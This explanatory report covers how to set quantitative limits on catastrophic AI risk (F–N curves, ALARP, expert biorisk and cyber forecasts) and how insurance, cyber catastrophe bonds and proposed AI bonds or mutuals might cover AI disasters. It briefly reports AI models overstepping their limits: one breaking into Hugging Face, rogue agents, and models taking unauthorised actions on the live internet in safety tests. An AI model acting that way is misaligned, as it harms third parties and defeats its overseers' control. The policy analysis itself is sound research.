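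According to Koessler and colleagues, the risk of death to a member of the public from a British nuclear plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is that, for people who live within a mile of a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. If other accidents kill five Americans in 10,000 each year, the limit is five in ten million a year. The commission uses its safety goals mainly to judge whether plants in general need a new safety measure.

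### Frequency–fatality curves

A limit on each person's risk treats 100 separate deaths the same as one accident that kills 100 people. Regulators who want to distinguish them use a frequency–fatality curve, or F–N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the expected number of accidents per year that kill N or more people. The regulator draws a limit that slopes downwards, so that larger accidents must be rarer.

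British regulators consider a site intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likely to happen there more than once in 5,000 years. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at almost the same number of people but specifies no frequency.

Suppose a chemical plant could have two kinds of disaster. A fire that kills 60 people has a yearly chance of one in 10,000, and a gas leak that kills 300 has a yearly chance of one in 8,000. Each is within the British limit. The curve, however, adds up every accident that kills at least 50:

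F(50) = 1/10,000 + 1/8,000 = 0.000225 a year

That is about once in 4,400 years, so the plant exceeds the limit. An operator that checked the fire and the leak separately would have missed this. US officials once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same in total. An AI developer that assesses biological weapons, hacking and loss of control one at a time needs similarly strict limits for each.

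The regulator also has to choose how steeply the line falls. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the British limit for 1,000 deaths is once in 100,000 years. Some countries use a steeper line because they consider one huge disaster worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency for 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. An AI company copying another industry's limit could therefore choose between figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

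British law requires operators to make risks between the unacceptable and broadly acceptable levels "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, extended this approach from nuclear power to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

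In the example, the gas leak causes an average of 0.0375 deaths a year, or 0.75 over 20 years. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, eliminating the leak is worth £1.5 million. The operator would have to pay for a valve that eliminates the leak if it cost £1 million, and probably if it cost £3 million, but not if it cost £50 million. Legal guidance quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* adds that this judgement should take account of large numbers of people dying at once, which strengthens the case for the valve.

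The British limit on large accidents, like FEMA's damage figure, is closer to an indicator than to a binding trigger. HSE once estimated that about 50 of some 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the 50-person criterion. Yet according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its policy is not to enforce improvements when the only concern is how many people could die in a single accident. Instead, it asks operators of such sites to adopt cheap measures voluntarily.

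### A lower severity class for the 737 MAX

A company can avoid a strict limit by placing a failure in a less severe class. US aviation rules allow a higher probability for less serious failures:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, discomfort or minor injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
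| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched up too steeply. Boeing had to classify how severe it would be if the software did this by mistake, and rated the failure as "major" in normal flight because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. This rating allowed the failure to be 10,000 times as probable as a catastrophic one. It also allowed Boeing to rely on a single sensor and do less detailed safety analysis. During development, Boeing roughly quadrupled how far the software could move the tail at one time, but did not raise the rating.

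In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from one sensor made the software push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. US accident investigators found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions without reproducing the several alarms that a sensor failure would set off simultaneously. Boeing never applied the one-in-a-billion limit to this failure, so the limit could not have helped.

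The rating alone doesn't prove that Boeing meant to evade the limit, because the company may have honestly overestimated pilots. US prosecutors later charged it with conspiring to deceive the regulator about MCAS, but that case concerned information the regulator used to decide on pilot training. Whatever its intent, Boeing itself chose the severity class, and a favourable assumption about how pilots would behave saved it work.

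Google's distinction between "significant" and "severe" harm has a similar weak point. A developer that assumes its staff will quickly notice a misbehaving model could place the model in the lower severity class, which needs no safety case. A probability limit therefore needs independent checks of both the severity class and the probability.

### What a catastrophe model needs

To estimate a 1-in-200-year loss, insurers use the same kind of model that prices catastrophe bonds. It has three main components:

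- Hazard: a catalogue of possible events and how often each occurs, such as 10,000 simulated years of hurricanes with their paths and wind speeds.
- Exposure: the people or property that an event could hit. For a hurricane, this means each building's location, value and construction.
- Vulnerability: how much damage an event of a given strength does to them. A wind of 120 miles per hour might destroy 20% of a wooden house's value and 5% of a concrete one's.

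The computer runs each simulated storm over the map, adds up the damage and applies the terms of the insurance policies. If losses exceed $1 billion in 50 of the 10,000 simulated years, $1 billion is the 1-in-200-year loss.

For AI, exposure is the easiest component to estimate. Researchers know roughly how many people, hospitals and power stations there are, though not which of them depend on the same AI model. Past epidemics and cyberattacks provide some evidence on vulnerability, but defences change, and AI also helps defenders.

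The hazard component is the main gap. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts cannot yet list the possible catastrophes, so they have no full set of events to assign probabilities to. It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team estimate their likelihood and cost, as an insurance underwriter would. This could produce a longer list, but no one could show that it was complete. Human attackers, unlike hurricanes, also adapt to defences.

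### Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

Without a hazard catalogue, researchers mostly ask experts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. They estimated the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

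| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

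The survey's sample is a weakness. The forum post *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* notes that only 3% of the roughly 1,500 experts the institute invited completed the survey, which took 5 to 15 hours. People who spend that long on a survey may worry about the subject more than their colleagues do.

The institute later had a rare chance to check forecasts against an experiment. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict what share would complete all three core tasks, and reported the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median prediction was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The results were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that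 was not statistically significant. Virologists made the least accurate predictions, although they knew the most about the work.

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and, some months later, overestimated how useful it would be in a laboratory. Because the errors go in opposite directions, no simple correction would fix the estimates. The trial is also going out of date as models improve.

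The forecasts of an outbreak changed little after the forecasters learned the results. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Before the results, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

In the first survey, experts said that the risk would be five times as high if AI matched the virologists. AI had done so by the second survey, yet the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%. The two groups were different, and the second survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Even so, the comparison suggests that forecasters don't fully apply their own conditional forecasts once the condition is met, and capability thresholds depend on forecasts of this kind.

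Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used a simple model to estimate the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist or very small group. He estimated that AI that greatly helped with both laboratory work and planning would raise this chance from 0.15% to 1.0% if nobody added safeguards. His 90% range for the 1.0% figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. The median estimate from eleven reviewers was an increase from 0.1% to 0.6%.

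Righetti calculates that his estimate means 12,000 extra deaths in an average year, equivalent to about $100 billion, and concludes that such AI would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But OpenAI's figure describes the size of a disaster, and an epidemic in Righetti's model would be large enough to qualify however unlikely it was. His $100 billion is an average over many years, nearly all without an epidemic, so he is in effect treating a harm threshold as a risk threshold, which OpenAI has not done.

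### A model of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common enough to provide some data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack for the nonprofit SaferAI. For each one,

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimated these four factors for attackers without AI, then asked how each would change if attackers had a model that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty. This connects a test score to a loss in dollars, which ordinary capability thresholds don't do.

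The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert made 50 estimates for a single type of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, and then revised them after a discussion. The researchers could not repeat this for all nine types of attack, so they used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts.

The AI available in 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine cases and reduced it in the other two. The reductions arose partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and cut off the worst outcomes. This looks more like a fault in the method than evidence that AI hinders hackers. For the one attack that both groups assessed, the human experts predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts did, some more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise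 against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Much of the difficulty comes from multiplying uncertain estimates, because their errors can multiply too. Suppose 100 gangs each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes a $200,000 loss. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If all four factors are really twice as high, the expected loss is $160 million, sixteen times the original estimate.

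Human experts are an uncertain standard for judging simulated ones. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) found that two human panels answering the same cyber questions differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one panel, which shows that it can imitate a panel. Because nobody knows the right answers, the result doesn't show whether the model can estimate risk.

AI models can also give similar estimates without having a good basis for them. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. For 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question, the range was 0% to 70%, with a median of 5%. The models may agree because they learned from similar text. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that asking AI systems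 how dangerous AI systems are is somewhat circular.

Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, argue that a risk model's total may be only a lower bound because each model covers only a few chosen scenarios. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is acceptable. Models may still be good enough to rank safeguards. For example, two teams whose estimates of yearly damage differ tenfold might still agree that screening DNA orders would prevent more damage than another measure.

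Better survey questions could help too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. If each level came with a number of deaths, the answers would provide rough points for an F–N curve.

### Should risk limits determine capability thresholds?

The laboratory trial shows how developers could derive capability thresholds from an acceptable level of risk, as Koessler and colleagues advise. Forecasters put the yearly chance of a large outbreak at 0.3% if only 5% of novices succeeded in a future trial, and at 0.7% if 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. A regulator willing to accept an increase of 0.4 percentage points would set the capability threshold at a 25% success rate with AI.

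Campos and colleagues add safeguards to the calculation. Once a regulator has set the acceptable risk and testers have measured the AI model's capability, the risk model determines how strong the safeguards must be. If the developer cannot make them that strong, it has to stop.

One argument for this approach is that it gives different dangers a common unit. A company that sets its thresholds for hacking and biology by intuition may accept 50 times more risk in one than in the other without noticing. Another argument is that a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk remains is acceptable, and a limit set a year earlier makes this harder. A risk limit also leaves developers free to find cheaper safeguards, as long as they work.

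Such a limit needs a period, an area and a baseline. Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months, which fits a company's budget cycle but could miss a weapon that takes three years to build. The area may have to be the whole world. They recommend limiting the absolute rather than the relative increase over the baseline, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from sharks. It is less clear whether the baseline should be a world without AI or one that already has competitors' models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers use inconsistent baselines, so two companies' "small" increases may not be comparable.

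#### Unreliable estimates

The main objection to such limits is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably, and the studies so far support it. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and would not base any decision on an estimate alone. A company whose estimate exceeded a limit might instead have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

Nuclear engineers also began without a record of disasters. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 analysed a meltdown as a combination of failures by pumps, valves and operators, and estimated its chance at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. A review panel found in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The following year, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted, after US plants had run for only a few hundred reactor-years in total. The study's ranking of dangers proved more useful than its overall estimate, because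 it had correctly identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as major dangers, and the accident involved both. AI developers start from a worse position because they can't list the parts of their systems and how each one fails, as engineers can for a reactor.

British experts made the same objection to limits for nuclear power. Many thought the risks were too uncertain to quantify and too hard for the public to grasp. HSE published its figures anyway because it believed people ought to have an accurate account of the risks around them.

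A rough estimate may also be enough if it is far from the limit. If the British line were extended in proportion, it would allow an accident with 100,000 deaths once in ten million years. The experts in the 2025 survey thought that certain AI abilities would add 1.2 percentage points a year to the chance of an epidemic that deadly, which is 120,000 times what the line would allow. Even if their estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still exceed the limit. Regulators meant that limit for a single chemical site, and society might accept far more risk from a technology that could cure diseases. In that case, a government should decide how much more, instead of leaving each company to decide by releasing a model.

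#### Low estimates

Risk limits also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. An estimate involves so many judgements that a company can reach the answer it wants and still appear rigorous. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of an attack to different assessors, so that none of them can steer the overall estimate, and having regulators check the work.

Capability thresholds have a similar problem, because a company can test its model half-heartedly. But an outsider with access to the model can check the result by repeating the test, while a judgement about how many terrorists will attempt an attack next year is much harder to check. Independent assessors would therefore matter even more under a risk limit than they do now.

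#### Harm without an upper bound

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) that even the worst bridge collapse cannot kill a billion people, while the harm from AI has no such limit short of extinction. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. They also doubt that any list of foreseeable paths to disaster will include the one that matters.

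Average harm is a poor basis for a limit. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing eight billion people adds 8,000 expected deaths a year, and a one-in-10,000 chance adds 800,000. The total depends almost entirely on the probability of the worst outcome, which researchers know least about.

Collman and colleagues nevertheless ask each developer to publish its estimate of the total risk, including from dangers it has not thought of, along with the chance that its tests miss something and the risk it is willing to accept. Even a guess gives critics something definite to challenge. Collman and colleagues expect that honest figures would show the risk to be unacceptable, and that companies avoid publishing them for this reason.

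An F–N curve partly solves the problem of averages, because a regulator can set a separate limit for extinction, and reducing smaller harms can't make up for exceeding it. Someone still has to estimate whether a developer meets that limit. If it were 1%, and the estimates ranged as widely as those of the 1,321 researchers, some assessors would put the risk far below the limit and others dozens of times above it, so the result would depend more on who was chosen to assess the risk than on what limit was chosen.

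## Insurance and bonds for cyber and AI catastrophes

Expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary too widely for an insurer to base a premium on them. But insurers have sold cover against cyberattacks since the late 1990s, and cyberattacks present some of the same problems. People cause them, attackers' methods change quickly, and victims often can't tell who was responsible.

### Classifying cyberattacks

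PCS, which assigns serial numbers to American storms, also tracks cyber losses. According to Verisk, it records an attack on a single policyholder if the insured loss is at least $20 million, and a cyber catastrophe if the industry's insured losses reach $250 million, ten times the threshold for a US storm. PCS also counts losses under "silent" cover, where a policy pays for a cyberattack even though it doesn't mention them. Otherwise, the total for NotPetya would have left out claims like Merck's, which were made under property insurance.

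Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre measures what a cyber event costs the whole economy, including uninsured losses. The insurer CFC and the law firm Weightmans launched it as an independent nonprofit. It considers events that could cost more than £100 million, affect several organisations and leave enough data to assess (CIR Magazine's *CMC launches first ever cyber event severity scale*). A technical committee then rates each event on a five-category scale modelled on the one for hurricanes. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, chairs the committee, and its members come from outside the insurance industry (SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*).

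The category depends on the total financial loss and the number of organisations that lost £1,000 or more in their UK operations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks*. The loss includes business interruption at the victim and its suppliers, and the cost of rebuilding computer systems. Neither measure depends on who carried out the attack, so the committee can avoid the argument that kept Merck and its insurers in court for years.

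The attackers' identity helped determine what counted as one event in the Cyber Monitoring Centre's first ruling, in June 2025. The ruling concerned the attacks that had disrupted the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op that April. The centre treated them as a single Category 2 event that cost between £270 million and £440 million, partly because one group had claimed responsibility for both (CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2*). It left out Harrods, which criminals had attacked in the same period.

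The second ruling, in October, concerned an attack on Jaguar Land Rover that had stopped the carmaker's production for weeks. The centre estimated the damage at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and found that more than 5,000 organisations were affected, Reinsurance News reported. The attackers had hit only one company, but the losses of its suppliers and dealers made the event systemic. The centre classed the attack as Category 3, which covers losses from £1 billion to £5 billion, according to NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025).

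The loss, about $2.5 billion, was well above the dollar threshold in California's SB 53. But an identical attack carried out by an AI model on its own might fall outside the law's definition, because the law counts property damage and much of the loss came from missed production.

Leiserson (2025), in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, suggests using the categories as triggers. An insurer could explicitly exclude Category 5 events, and a reinsurer or a government could promise to pay above a certain category. Broad categories would make these contracts easier to settle when loss estimates are uncertain. For example, the whole range of estimates for Jaguar Land Rover falls within Category 3, but the estimate for the retailers was too imprecise to settle a contract that paid out at £350 million.

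The sponsor of such a contract would bear considerable basis risk, because an attack can cost the economy billions while insurers pay little. The committee aims to rule within 30 days, but each of these rulings took nearly two months. WiredGov's *Cyber Monitoring Centre Launched* had warned that assessments might take longer in 2025.

An independent assessment is still better than judging attacks by their press coverage. In a 2024 trial, the centre found that some of the most discussed attacks were not the most damaging to the British economy. Computer Weekly gives the example of the 2023 attack on the file transfer service MOVEit, which exposed the personal data of around 64 million people.

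### Cyber catastrophe bonds

In November 2023, the insurer Axis sponsored the first cyber catastrophe bond in public debt markets, a $75 million issue, according to Insurance Journal. Three more followed in December. A table from the Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry think tank, shows that three of the four had indemnity triggers. Swiss Re's bond used an industry-loss estimate from the data company PERILS.

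The preference for indemnity makes sense because cyberattacks have no good equivalent of a hurricane's central pressure. The number of infected computers is a poor guide to losses, since a virus on 10,000 office laptops may do less damage than one on a single hospital's servers. The insurer Beazley's first public bond covered events above $300 million, according to Tech Monitor. Its $300 million bond of December 2025 also has an indemnity trigger and covers single occurrences, but Beazley marketed the cover as starting at $1 billion (Artemis (2025)).

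Each of these contracts has to define what counts as one occurrence. The hours clauses used in storm contracts suit software poorly, because malicious code can go unnoticed for months and then do all its damage in an afternoon. The insurer Chubb sponsored the first public cyber bond to add up losses over a period, which makes that definition less important.

Attribution can also affect an indemnity bond indirectly. ITPro's *UK insurer announces ‘world-first’ cyber catastrophe bond* notes that standard cyber policies exclude state-sponsored attacks. If the sponsor owes its customers nothing for an attack, it has no loss to pass on to investors. If it pays doubtful claims anyway, investors may argue that a state was behind the attack and that the sponsor should have refused.

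Public cyber bonds totalled $1.235 billion at the end of 2025, up from $785 million a year earlier (AM Best figures, reported by Artemis). That is about 2% of the catastrophe bond market. No new sponsor joined in 2025, and analysts at the rating agency S&P thought Axis and Swiss Re were unlikely to renew their cover (Artemis). Investors are therefore willing to take on a man-made, fast-changing risk, but so far only in small amounts and from a few insurers that already know cyber insurance.

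### Insurers exclude AI

Most business insurance policies predate generative AI and never mention it, so they may cover its mistakes by default. More than 60 insurance groups have now asked state regulators to let them exclude AI losses from business policies, most of them using standard wording that became available in January 2026. Regulators have approved more than 80% of these requests, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Insurers with approval don't have to exclude AI, and some may not. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to.

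An exclusion is the reverse of a trigger, since it defines when a policy will not pay. One filed by the insurer W.R. Berkley bars claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Suppose a customer slips on a wet shop floor and her lawyer alleges that an AI system had scheduled the cleaning. The shop could lose its cover even if the allegation were false, because the wording does not require the insurer to prove that AI played any part.

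Existing cyber policies may also fail to cover what a rogue AI agent does if they define a "user" as an employee or contractor. After OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, a review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised them to check how their policies define the word.

Companies can buy dedicated AI insurance, but coverage is limited to about $25 million to $50 million per customer. Munich Re's version, available since 2018, has an unusually clear trigger. The insurer and the customer agree on an accuracy or error rate for a particular AI system, and the policy pays out if the system does worse. This suits a tool that screens mortgage applications, because its errors can be counted, but it would be little use for a catastrophe that has never happened.

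AI developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Insurers could probably bear one very large claim, but they worry more about a fault in one model causing thousands of claims at once, because three developers supply more than 80% of the models that businesses build on.

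CSIS, a Washington think tank, thinks these exclusions threaten AI adoption. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored its report and designed one of the remedies the report recommends. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such fears are exaggerated, because existing policies pay some AI claims and a separate market should develop, as one did for cyber. That may well happen for everyday mistakes, but the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and cyber policies still exclude some of the worst attacks.

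### What $50 million a year would buy

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers sponsor their own catastrophe bonds. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on its score in a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent rating of its safety practices. Developers might buy the cover voluntarily to protect themselves against lawsuits, or a government could require it for a licence.

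The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% of the collateral a year and a risk multiple of 4 to 6, which is high because nobody can model the risk well. It calculates the developer's annual payment as

annual payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the collateral

If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would buy about $357 million of cover at a rate of 14%, or $500 million at 10%.

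The formula adds the expected loss on top of the multiple, which bond investors usually don't do, so by their measure the developers would be paying a multiple of 5 to 7. If the multiple were 4 to 6 by that measure, the developers would pay 8% to 12% of the cover, and $50 million would buy between $417 million and $625 million of it.

Either way, the bonds would run out before damage reached the $1 billion threshold in California's definition of a catastrophe. AI Frontiers describes its estimate as a floor and projects that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. The developers could afford more than the floor. At the proposal's rates, $1 billion of cover would cost each of the five $20 million to $28 million a year, and they already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. But they could not afford to cover the hundreds of billions in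 OpenAI's definition of severe harm, since $200 billion of cover would cost at least $20 billion a year.

The 2% expected loss is a bold guess. For an all-or-nothing bond, it means a 1-in-50 chance of a disaster each year, or about 18% over ten years. The high multiple gives investors some protection if the guess is too low. If the true expected loss were 5%, they would still receive 2 to 2.8 times that, close to the multiple on Jamaica's hurricane bond.

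AI Frontiers argues that even a failed bond sale would be useful, because it would suggest that AI is more dangerous than developers or regulators had assumed. But a sale might equally fail because investors didn't understand the trigger.

### Three possible triggers for an AI bond

The proposal leaves the choice of trigger to experiments in the market, but it describes three possibilities. Under the first, the bond would pay when a court awards damages against the developer. A court is well suited to attributing the harm because it is independent and can examine evidence of the cause. But courts are slow. The World Trade Center litigation took five years, which is longer than most catastrophe bonds last. A court can also award damages only if the developer is legally liable.

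A parametric trigger would allow faster payment. AI Frontiers gives the example of an AI that gains access to resources above a certain level without human direction. But a bond triggered by this kind of behaviour might have paid in full in the summer of 2026, with hardly any victims to compensate. The breach of Hugging Face caused no substantial damage. The UK AI Security Institute then found that models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety tests, according to CSIS.

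The developer would also hold most of the evidence. As the bond's sponsor, it could gain by exaggerating what its model did, whereas under an ordinary capability threshold it gains by playing this down. Investors would therefore want an outside body to keep the logs.

The third possibility is an industry-loss trigger, which pays once AI losses across all developers pass a set amount. This avoids the question of which company was at fault, but someone still has to decide which losses AI caused, and no equivalent of PCS exists to do it. A careful developer would also share the cost of a careless one's mistakes. AI Frontiers acknowledges this and suggests that the safety-linked surcharge could make up for it.

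The three can be combined. In one version, a technical failure would move the money into escrow until a court decided whether to release it. This would stop investors from withdrawing their money before a trial, but victims would still have to wait for the verdict.

### Letting the developer write the trigger

A related design, the AI risk bond, is meant for the unpredictable behaviour of current systems. Each developer would define its own trigger before selling the bond, and accredited auditors would rate the trigger and the developer's safety practices. Supporters argue that nobody can list every way an AI system might fail, so a standard set of triggers would soon be out of date.

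Proponents of AI catastrophe bonds expect the market to discipline developers through the price of the bonds. Suppose a bond pays out if an AI system does more than a certain amount of harm, and investors think the system will probably do some good but are unsure how much. Investors will accept a lower return if the developer makes the system safer on average. They will also accept a lower return if the developer discloses enough to make them more certain about what the system will do, because a very bad outcome then seems less likely. Developers would therefore save money by being careful and open.

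But a developer can also lower the price by making the trigger harder to reach. Investors lose their money when the bond pays, so they benefit from a definition that excludes most disasters. They would probably accept a lower return for a trigger that is too narrow, although supporters expect them to demand a higher one. A vague trigger would worry investors, but a precise one that covered very little would not. Potential victims would benefit from a broader definition, but they take no part in the sale. Auditors could represent the victims if they judged how much harm the bond would cover as well as how clearly the developer had defined the trigger.

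### A developers' mutual and a government backstop

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating catastrophic cover from ordinary AI insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, led the paper, whose 37 authors include researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI governance organisation GovAI. Like insurers, the paper uses "catastrophic" for losses starting at roughly hundreds of millions of dollars. It uses "societal-scale" for the much larger disasters that AI policies usually call catastrophic.

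For ordinary policies, Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by a fault in the underlying model, since no individual customer can control that risk. They admit that without detailed technical records, it will often be impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's own settings caused a loss. They also want policies to state when several losses count as one event. Suppose a model learned a false medical fact from one bad dataset, which cost 1,000 clinics $2 million each. A reinsurance contract that covers losses above $1 billion per event would pay if it counted losses from the same dataset as one event. Otherwise it would pay nothing, because each clinic's loss would be far below the threshold.

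They suggest several layers of cover for the catastrophes themselves. One is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. American nuclear operators have one, and its members inspect each other and pay for safety research because each would suffer from another's accident. In *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, Afroze proposes a similar arrangement for AI agents, based on the clubs in which shipowners have insured one another since 1855.

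The government would pay for losses above the mutual's limit that the industry could not cover. The model is the Price-Anderson Act, which divides the cost of a nuclear accident into three layers. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, reactor operators collectively cover about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Trout and colleagues prefer this to the terrorism insurance programme, which they call a straight subsidy and which may have made insured companies less careful.

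The nuclear layers would be harder to build for AI. The nuclear industry's $13 billion is spread across roughly 100 reactors in the United States, or about $130 million for each. To raise the same amount, five AI developers would have to contribute $2.6 billion each, probably just as the disaster was cutting the value of all five. They are also direct competitors and may not want a rival's engineers to inspect their models.

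A reactor accident is also easy to recognise because the locations of reactors are known, but a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies in different countries. CSIS therefore wants the law to specify in advance what kind of model failure qualifies, how large the combined losses must be and who certifies the event. It warns that lawyers could otherwise spend the programme's first decade arguing over the trigger. A deadline for the certifier would also help, because the Treasury went a long time after the Boston bombing without saying whether the attack qualified.

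The three schemes leave different parts of the trigger open:

| Part | AI Frontiers' bond | AI risk bond | Mutual with a backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Court awards, a technical event or industry losses | Developer's choice | Losses in each layer |
| Measurer | A court, or a body that does not yet exist | Auditors rate the terms before the sale | For the backstop, an authority named in law |
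| Level | None set | Developer's choice | None set for AI |
| Event definition | None | Developer's choice | CSIS wants one in law |
| Attribution | A court, or any loss that AI caused | Behaviour that departs from the developer's stated aims or safety rules | A defined kind of model failure |
| Shape | Some or all of the collateral | Some or all of the collateral | Layers |
| Consequence | Money for damages | Money for victims | Industry pays first, then government |
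| Revision and dispute | Left to the contract | Terms fixed before the sale | Left to members and legislators |

### When the payer suffers too

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because storms seldom affect the stock market. An AI disaster probably would, so investors in AI catastrophe bonds could lose their principal and much of the value of their technology shares at the same time. AI Frontiers answers that a fund could hold the bonds and bet against technology stocks. That would work for some funds, but the bet loses money whenever the stocks rise, and another investor has to take the other side.

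Most of the harm from a catastrophe might come from the economic reaction, which a bond with a narrow trigger would miss. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, including $56 billion for lives and property. Part of the rest came from the sudden loss of insurance, which grounded aircraft and stopped construction because lenders required cover. Property damage alone, the only loss a narrow bond might count, made up little more than a quarter of the total.

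Bonds and mutuals may also fail to pay for a catastrophe. A bond may mature before anyone discovers the harm, and a mutual's members may all be insolvent by the time claims arrive. Collateral held in a trust is safer from a developer's bankruptcy, but no financial contract can compensate people for extinction. AI Frontiers says its bonds are for smaller disasters, but argues that linking their price to safety would make the worst ones less likely too.

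That incentive would be weak at the proposed size. Each developer's share of the $500 million of cover would be $100 million. If a poor safety score raised a developer's rate from 10% to 14%, it would pay an extra $4 million a year, far less than it could lose by delaying a major model.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurance had largely failed to make customers safer. Insurers competed on price, asked shallow questions about security and often reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance further attacks. CSIS replies that cyber insurers never had the means to check their customers' security, and that AI insurers could have them from the start. It recommends a shared database of AI incidents and licensed bodies to verify AI systems. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require standard incident data. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company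 already requires customers to meet a safety standard with quarterly tests to be covered, but it has not yet shown that they have fewer accidents.

Even with better checks, a limit on the payout would weaken an insurer's incentive to make disasters less severe. An insurer that has promised at most $50 million loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion. It has good reason to prevent the disaster, but no financial reason to pay for measures that would only keep a $1 billion disaster from becoming a $100 billion one.
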